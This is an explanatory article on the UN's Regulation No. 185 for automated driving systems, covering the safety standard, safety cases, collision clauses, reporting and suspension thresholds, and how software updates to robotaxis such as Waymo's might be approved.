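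Regulation No. 185 takes effect six months after the United Nations (2026) sent the formal notice on July 30, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 members object. Blocking it would take 13 members, which looks unlikely because more than half of the members took part in the June vote and all of those agreed, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules would enter into force sooner, in about a month.

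The central principle is that an ADS must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The rules don't specify how safely such a person drives. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents from the UN meetings, the manufacturer explains how it has interpreted the standard. It may compare the ADS with a reference driver or assess the car's behaviour directly, and the drafters don't presume that either approach is better. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027. The Regulation is due to take effect about two months earlier.

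To show that its ADS meets the standard, a manufacturer has to submit a safety case. It also needs a safety management system, meaning the people and procedures that keep risk under control from the first design to the last car in service. Independent auditors have to check that system periodically. GlobalAutoRegs lists some of what authorities would look for under the draft guidance, including a safety policy that recognises the risks of automated driving and a description of how the company involves its staff in a culture of safety. Such an audit can expose a careless company, but it can't show whether the cars make particular errors, such as failing to stop for school buses.

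The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, explains that manufacturers must show their simulators are credible and must understand where they are not. Authorities can demand demonstrations or more tests.

In September 2026 the UK submitted a list of inconsistencies in Regulation No. 185 (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The list includes requirements with no matching assessment, as well as assessments that don't correspond to any requirement.

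### "Shall not cause a collision"

The January draft requires the ADS to try to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid, which is easy to accept. It also requires, as Sidley quotes it, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". This seems to conflict with the safety case, which allows some residual risk. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week and causes one collision per 10 million miles would break this clause about every five weeks, even if it were far safer than careful drivers. No amount of testing could show that a fleet will never cause a collision.

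An older UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, requires that the system not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", as quoted by Lexploria, a legal research site. The newer sentence has no such qualification, although the word "cause" excludes a crash in which another driver runs into a waiting robotaxi.

The standards body SAE proposed a practical interpretation in spring 2026. As GlobalAutoRegs describes it, a manufacturer whose ADS is involved in a collision during approval testing would have to find the root cause. If the ADS played a part, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause. A collision during testing would therefore not automatically fail the car. Collisions after release would go through the reporting system instead.

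Others wanted to change the guidance on reporting, which gave "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal would delete the example because some collisions are unavoidable or not caused by the ADS, and the reason given for another is that manufacturers must report collisions anyway, as critical occurrences.

The two requirements can coexist if the clause applies to each event and the safety case applies to the overall rate. A human driver who causes a crash has broken a rule but usually keeps their licence. Similarly, one collision caused by an ADS could oblige the manufacturer to investigate and fix the cause without being treated as proof that the whole system is unreasonably dangerous.

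The term "cause" also needs a definition. A robotaxi that brakes for a shadow can help cause a rear-end crash even if the driver behind gets the blame. Root causes are also harder to find in learned components. Engineers can identify the frame in which a network stopped detecting a cyclist and still not know why it did, and retraining the network on similar frames may change its behaviour in other situations.

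### Should there be a numerical pass mark?

The UN rules contain no maximum crash rate. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026).

There are good reasons for this. Developers can't prove before release that a new system has a low death rate, because the test would take hundreds of millions of miles. A single limit would also be too lax for a car that drives only on safe freeways and perhaps too strict for one that drives in a crowded city centre. If the tests were fixed, developers could tune a car to pass them. And the drafters would have had to agree on the measures first. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that they couldn't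 agree even on guidance for analysing how critical a test scenario is, and that their testing group dropped the attempt.

The main objection is that without a number, the manufacturer largely sets its own standard. Suppose one company estimates that careful drivers have an injury crash every 300,000 miles and another estimates every 400,000. A car that has one every 350,000 miles passes by the first estimate and fails by the second. Mutual recognition makes this worse. A car approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks, so a manufacturer could apply wherever the authority is easiest to persuade.

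The case against a pass mark is convincing for deaths before release, but much weaker for common harms once a fleet is on the road. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week provides enough data within a few weeks to tell whether its injury crash rate is well below that of human drivers, and its operator can count violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Regulators could set numerical limits for both without claiming to know the death rate in advance. A looser limit would also be better than none, provided that meeting it didn't excuse a known defect.

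Countries can add such detail themselves. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative said that its national rules would build on the global draft with more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that China has since published a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

### Britain and the United States

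Britain checks driving systems before they go into use. Its Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three safety standards, according to the Scottish Law Commission: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, and safer than the average driver. Some people they consulted thought all three were too low. Parliament chose careful and competent drivers as the benchmark in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

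A company must also take responsibility for each self-driving vehicle. According to the UK government, this "Authorised Self-Driving Entity" may be the manufacturer, a software designer or a joint venture, and the authority will check its reputation and finances. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that if recorded data show the ADS was driving when a crash happened, the entity is liable, not the person in the car.

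US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and there is no federal safety standard specifically for ADSs. The United States supported the global rules, but under the 1998 Agreement it only has to consider adopting them. If it decides it can't, it explains why to the forum in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. A flexible safety case doesn't meet the federal requirement that vehicle standards be specific and objective.

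NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance. It is accepting public comments until at least July 2027. For now, federal control comes mostly after release, through investigations and recalls like those over the school buses. The British approach can stop a bad system before it hurts anyone, but an approval authority faces the same shortage of evidence as the developer. Under the US approach, that evidence comes from public roads, and other road users bear the risk while it accumulates.

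### Warning signs before a crash

Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, because they reveal a problem only after harm has occurred. Leading indicators, such as near misses, hard braking and violations, happen more often and can give an earlier warning. According to GlobalAutoRegs' October 2026 summaries, the European Commission tested two leading indicators on recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

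Even an indicator this good is a poor alarm for individual cars, because crashes are so rare that nearly all its alarms would be false. It is more useful for comparing the same fleet at different times. For example, a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of driving it flags as dangerous, in the week after an update, shows that something has changed.

Measuring following distance wouldn't have revealed the school bus violations, so companies also need to count violations per encounter. Other useful counts for learned components include objects that one sensor detects and another misses, badly wrong predictions, and questions to remote assistants. A rise in any of these can mean the road or the software has changed, even if nobody has been hurt.

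### When to report

Under the UN rules, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, fit them with a data recorder, and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers report "systematic or repeated" departures from the driving requirements, as well as remote assistance that departs from the safety case. A single report is enough when one event reveals an unreasonable risk.

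Companies need to define "repeated" with a number to apply it consistently. Suppose a fleet normally runs five stop signs a week. Chance alone will produce ten or more in about 3% of weeks, so an alarm set at ten would go off falsely about once every seven months. If an update doubles the true rate, the alarm has a 54% chance of going off in the first week and a 79% chance within two weeks. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

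Weekly counts work badly for rare events. If a fleet passes one stopped bus every five weeks, most weekly counts are zero, and a doubling of the rate could go unnoticed for months. It makes more sense to investigate every such violation, because there are few of them and investigators may learn more from one clear video than from a year of counts.

### When to stop

Waymo's field safety criterion allows the company to suspend all or part of its service at once. Favarò and colleagues don't say what would trigger a suspension. A company that decides case by case will be under pressure to keep its cars running, so it is better to write the rules before the trouble starts. A set of rules might look like this, with every threshold invented:

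| Trigger | Response | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| A car passes a stopped school bus while a child is in the road | Within a day, keep cars away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times | Engineers have found and fixed the cause |
| Violations double in the week after an update | Return to the previous software | The new version handles the same encounters correctly in replay |
| The ADS may have caused a serious injury, and nobody can explain it within two days | Suspend service in similar conditions | A reviewer from outside the company accepts the explanation |

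Suspending a whole fleet can cause more injuries than it prevents. At the injury-crash rates given earlier, Waymo would have between one and two injury crashes over 2 million miles a week, and human drivers would have between seven and eight. If everyone drove themselves during a suspension, there would be about six more injury crashes a week. This is a strong reason not to suspend a safe fleet over a single kind of error.

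That argument is much weaker against a narrow restriction, such as the pause around school hours that the Austin school district requested. Keeping cars off particular streets at those hours would have disrupted service even less, and Waymo could have done it within a day of recognising the pattern.

Authorities may eventually be able to disable an ADS feature themselves. A UK paper for the UN drafting group, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes "remote termination", which keeps the feature off until someone lifts the order. Cars would have to reach a safe place before the order took effect, or it could leave hundreds of them stopped in traffic.

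### Approving updates

An authority approves a type of vehicle, but a robotaxi's software may change every few weeks. Another UN regulation, No. 156, already covers software updates, and a newer version requires an identification number for updates to registered vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This number identifies the software on a car but doesn't determine how large a change must be before the ADS needs a new approval. The drafting group still lists "system updates and thresholds" as future work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

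In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to a UN working group that manufacturers run an AI management system, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. This is a set of procedures covering training data, model development, testing, control of changes and monitoring in use. Authorities would regulate those procedures and wouldn't need a special test for each AI product or a new approval for each model update.

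The best argument for allowing updates without re-approval is speed. If an authority had needed eight weeks to re-approve Waymo's first school bus correction, the faulty version would have stayed on the road nearly twice as long. A company that has to wait for re-approval each time will also combine many changes into a few large releases, which are harder to check.

But the fault arrived in an update, the August 2025 release, which Waymo sent out despite having a review process, monitoring and a safety board. An auditor might have found all the procedures in order. Approving only the process would therefore remove an outside check on updates, which can bring new errors into the fleet. However, an authority that only read the paperwork for each update might have missed the error too.

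As a compromise, the amount of checking could depend on how much an update changes the car's behaviour. The company could run the old and new versions on the same 100,000 recorded situations. If the two versions choose clearly different actions in 300 of them, an outside assessor could examine those 300 and a random sample of the rest. The comparison should include a fixed set of situations that no update may get wrong, such as stopped school buses, emergency vehicles and closed roads. The company could release an urgent correction before its review and restrict where the cars drive until the review is finished.

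The size of a code change is a poor substitute for such a comparison, because a change in one part of the software can cause an error in another, as it did with the school buses. The problem is harder with end-to-end systems, where retraining a single network can change perception, prediction and planning together. Japan has asked the drafting group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements, citing the difficulty of seeing how they reach decisions, reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident.
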